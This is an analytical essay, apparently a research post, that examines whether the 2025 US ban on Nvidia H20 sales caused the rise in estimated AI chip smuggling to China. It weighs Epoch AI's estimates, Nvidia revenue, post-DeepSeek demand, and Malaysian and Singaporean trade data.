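Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two years overlap, but errors that affect both years alike would not change the growth between them. I made a rough calculation that treats each year's estimate as a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the value by the same amount. The chance that the number of chips rose is about 73% if the errors in the two years are unrelated, and about 92% if they are strongly related, with a correlation of 0.8. The chance that processing power rose is at least 91% in either case. These percentages assume that Epoch AI's model is sound, and it has a particular weakness in estimating the effect of the H20 ban.

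### Why the resale estimate cannot confirm the ban's effect

Epoch AI's resale estimate assumes that one seller handles at most 12,000 chips a year, but raises that ceiling to an annual rate of 40,000 for the months of the H20 ban. Fitting lognormal curves to these ranges gives an average of about 2,700 chips per seller per year in normal months and about 5,000 during the ban. The ban covered roughly a quarter of 2025, so the higher ceiling raises the average for the whole year by about a fifth. The average number of sellers barely changes between 2024 and 2025, because the 2025 range has a lower midpoint but is also wider, which raises the average. Without the higher ceiling, this reconstruction would show almost no growth in the average number of resold chips.

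Citing the resale estimate as evidence that the ban increased smuggling would therefore be circular. The higher ceiling makes sense for estimating a total, but journalists did not examine February or October 2025 as closely, so a seller of the same size could have gone unnoticed then. The buyer in the Supermicro case was already buying on a large scale in 2024. Applying the higher ceiling to both years would remove most of the growth on the resale side.

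The rest of the estimated growth must come from the part of the estimate that starts from known diversion cases. Splitting the largest of these, the Supermicro servers, between 2024 and 2025 takes judgement because prosecutors have not published yearly totals.

### Nvidia's growing output

Nvidia made far more chips in 2025, so smugglers had more to divert. Its revenue from data-centre computing products rose from $102.2 billion in the year to January 2025 to $162.4 billion in the following year, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). These figures include roughly $13 billion of H20s sold lawfully to China in the first year and $5 billion in the second. Without those sales, revenue grew by a factor of 1.8, from about $89 billion to $158 billion.

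Smuggling grew at nearly the same rate as the market. The number of smuggled chips rose by a factor of 1.66, and a B200 server cost 9% more than an H100 server, so the value of smuggled chips at US prices rose by a factor of about 1.7. Computing power gives a similar result. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, smuggled computing power would have reached 397,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. The actual total was 83,000 higher, so the factors that made smuggling grow faster than the market account for about a quarter of the increase.

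Smuggling's constant share of the market still needs an explanation. Smuggled H100s were available in 2024 within weeks and at small premiums, so a shortage of chips was not limiting smuggling. Higher output may have helped smugglers mainly by giving them cover, since a front company's order looks less suspicious when many companies in Southeast Asia are ordering thousands of chips for new data centres. But smuggling could grow only if buyers in China wanted the additional chips.

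### Chinese demand after DeepSeek

Demand was probably rising before the ban. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its success prompted other Chinese companies to use AI more widely, according to the security news site OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Traders were already offering Blackwell servers through companies in Vietnam and Taiwan, and some promised delivery in six weeks.

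Nvidia's lawful sales suggest the same conclusion. Nvidia billed customers in China $5.5 billion in the quarter to 27 April 2025, up from an average of $4.3 billion a quarter over the previous year. The H20 ban blocked a further $2.5 billion of deliveries in that quarter. If those deliveries had gone ahead, the total would have been almost 90% above the earlier average. But part of that rise was probably stockpiling.

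The effects of DeepSeek and the ban cannot simply be added together. While H20 sales to China were legal, Nvidia could meet much of the new demand. The ban stopped those sales just as more companies needed chips, so it probably caused more smuggling than the same ban would have a year earlier.

### Better networks and more investigation

In 2023 journalists found smugglers moving tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s that might have been stockpiled before the first general ban. Grunewald and Fist contrast this with later reports of brokers selling hundreds or thousands. A broker who has completed one delivery knows which suppliers ask few questions and which freight companies are reliable, so the next delivery is easier. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began in October 2023 and was still growing in 2025.

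Some of the growth could therefore be a delayed response to the October 2023 rule. Counting it that way gives the control changes a larger role than looking only at 2025 does. Smuggling can also respond quickly. Grunewald and Fist cite customs data showing that shipments of US chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine and faced new sanctions. But those were mostly ordinary chips, which many traders already stocked. AI servers are heavy, expensive and available from only a few makers, so a smuggling network for them probably takes longer to build.

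Growing scrutiny could also make smuggling seem to have increased more than it did. By March 2025 the United States was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrived there, Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times (Fortune, 2025). If investigators had uncovered, for example, 20% of smuggling in 2024 and 30% in 2025, a 10% rise in smuggling would have produced a 65% rise in known cases.

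The estimates could equally understate smuggling in 2025, since investigators have had less time to uncover that year's shipments. More cases may follow. Supermicro received a second subpoena from the US securities regulator on 28 April 2026, after one in 2024, according to Fortune (2026).

### Singapore's invoices

Nvidia's revenue from Singapore may reflect diversion, but it doesn't measure it directly. That revenue was $2.3 billion in the year to January 2023, $6.8 billion the next year and $23.7 billion the year after, or 18% of the company's total. Grunewald and Fist describe this 18% as exports to Singapore. They argue that the region could hardly have needed so many chips, so a reasonable share must have gone on to China.

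However, the figure reflects only where Nvidia sent its invoices. Nvidia reports that shipments to Singapore itself made up less than 2% of its revenue that year, or at most $2.6 billion, about a ninth of the amount billed there. Customers based outside the United States ordered less than 1% of the controlled data-centre products that Nvidia billed to Singapore in the first half of its 2026 financial year. That share would be worth at most $192 million, or fewer than 600 B200 servers.

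The chips in those sales could still have been diverted. Nvidia's direct customers include companies that build servers and sell them on, so a customer based in the United States may not be the final user. Nvidia could describe an order from Supermicro, or from Inspur's US affiliate Aivres, as American wherever the servers went afterwards.

Nvidia's reported China revenue depends heavily on how the company assigns sales to countries. In late 2025 it began to sort revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and its annual accounts no longer list Singapore separately. Nvidia's *Segment Information* shows that the new method alone raised reported China revenue for the year to January 2025 from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion. The additional $7.9 billion is not a measure of smuggling, because it can include lawful products and goods delivered outside China.

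### Malaysia's imports

Customs records are better evidence because they track shipments of goods. Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. Shipments in March came to almost $2 billion, more than three times February's. In April they reached a record $2.74 billion, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025).

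The March shipments came before the H20 ban, so the ban could have caused them only if buyers anticipated it. Tom's Hardware linked them to another control change, the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to apply from May. That rule would have restricted Malaysia's own supply, so legitimate data-centre companies had the same reason as smugglers to buy before May.

Malaysia also had many lawful uses for the chips. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn was assembling server racks in the state of Johor from 2023. Supermicro opened a plant there that began shipping in late 2024 and could produce up to 5,000 racks a month. A chip that enters Malaysia may therefore leave inside a server for an American customer. The customs category also covers ordinary computers, not only AI servers.

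The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records is more specific to smuggling, but it is a combined total for 2024 and 2025, so it cannot show how much the trade grew from one year to the next.

### Orders placed before the ban

In the largest known burst of shipments, $510 million worth of Supermicro servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, within weeks of the H20 ban. Buyers probably arranged most of these deliveries before the ban. If delivery took the six weeks that some traders promised, a server that arrived on 15 May was ordered by 3 April. A network with servers already in storage could have delivered faster, so some of the shipments may have been a response to the ban.

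Gate of the Era is harder to interpret. Its owners founded it in February 2025, before the H20 ban was announced, so the announcement cannot have prompted them. But the expectation of a ban could have, since speculation about one was already growing, as the Financial Times noted in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

### What would have happened without the ban

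If the United States had not restricted the H20 in April 2025, smuggling would probably still have grown. B200s would have reached dealers that spring, Chinese companies would have wanted more computing after DeepSeek's success, and existing smuggling networks would have kept delivering chips. The AI Diffusion Rule explains little of the rise, because its deadline mostly changed the timing of purchases within the same year.

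The ban's additional effect depends on how many H20 buyers turned to smuggled chips. By Nvidia's figures, it lost about $10.5 billion of H20 sales in the two quarters to July. If buyers had spent a tenth of that on smuggled chips instead, the amount would roughly equal the $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times traced. Epoch AI converts that $1 billion to 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. These are 22% of the estimated rise in the number of chips and 14% of the estimated rise in processing power, respectively.

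These shares are a reasonable rough estimate of the ban's effect. They are too high to the extent that some of the traced sales would have happened without the ban, and too low to the extent that the newspaper missed sales the ban caused. For the ban to explain the entire rise of 111,000 chips, buyers would have had to spend about $4.6 billion more on smuggled chips, or 44% of the lost H20 sales. That seems unlikely, because China's largest technology companies mostly avoided smuggled servers.

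The estimate depends more on what happened after July. Few H20s reached China in the rest of 2025, mainly because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying them. If the shortage had kept causing as much smuggling per week as estimated for the ban period, it would account for about 66,000 chips over the year, or 59% of the rise. That figure looks too high, because black-market sales dropped after the reversal and premiums were lower later in the year.

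It is also debatable whether US controls caused the later shortage. If the United States had never banned H20s, China might have kept accepting them, or it might equally have restricted them to protect its own chipmakers. In the second case, the shortage would have happened without any change in US policy.

### What data would settle the question

Monthly prices for the same chip, from before April until after July, would help separate the causes. If the premium on H200s rose in April while dealers sold more of them, buyers were probably replacing H20s. If premiums fell while sales rose, smuggling had probably become easier or chips more plentiful. The series would have to cover the H200 as well as the B200, because the B200 was too new to have a reliable price before the ban.

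Serial numbers would show how many chips had reached China and when Nvidia had sold them. Grunewald and Fist recommend software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. If owners had to use it regularly, investigators could check whether chips sold after April 2025 went missing more often than chips sold before. Collecting serial numbers by hand would be much harder. BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia and reportedly only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024, and Chinese law limits what it can investigate inside China.

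The most direct evidence on timing would be records that give both the order date and the shipment date. C4ADS traced 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, but that averages fewer than two a month, too few to show a response to the ban. Customs databases cover far more trade, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes one, released in October 2026, with estimates of where the world's AI chips end up. But customs records lack order dates, and smugglers mislabel their goods.

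The order books in the Supermicro case could fill that gap for the largest known network, if they are made public at the trial due in 2027. A jump in Chinese orders after 9 April would be strong evidence that the ban increased smuggling. If orders had already jumped in February, when Supermicro announced full production of B200 servers, the new chip would be the more likely cause, though expectation of a ban could have contributed.
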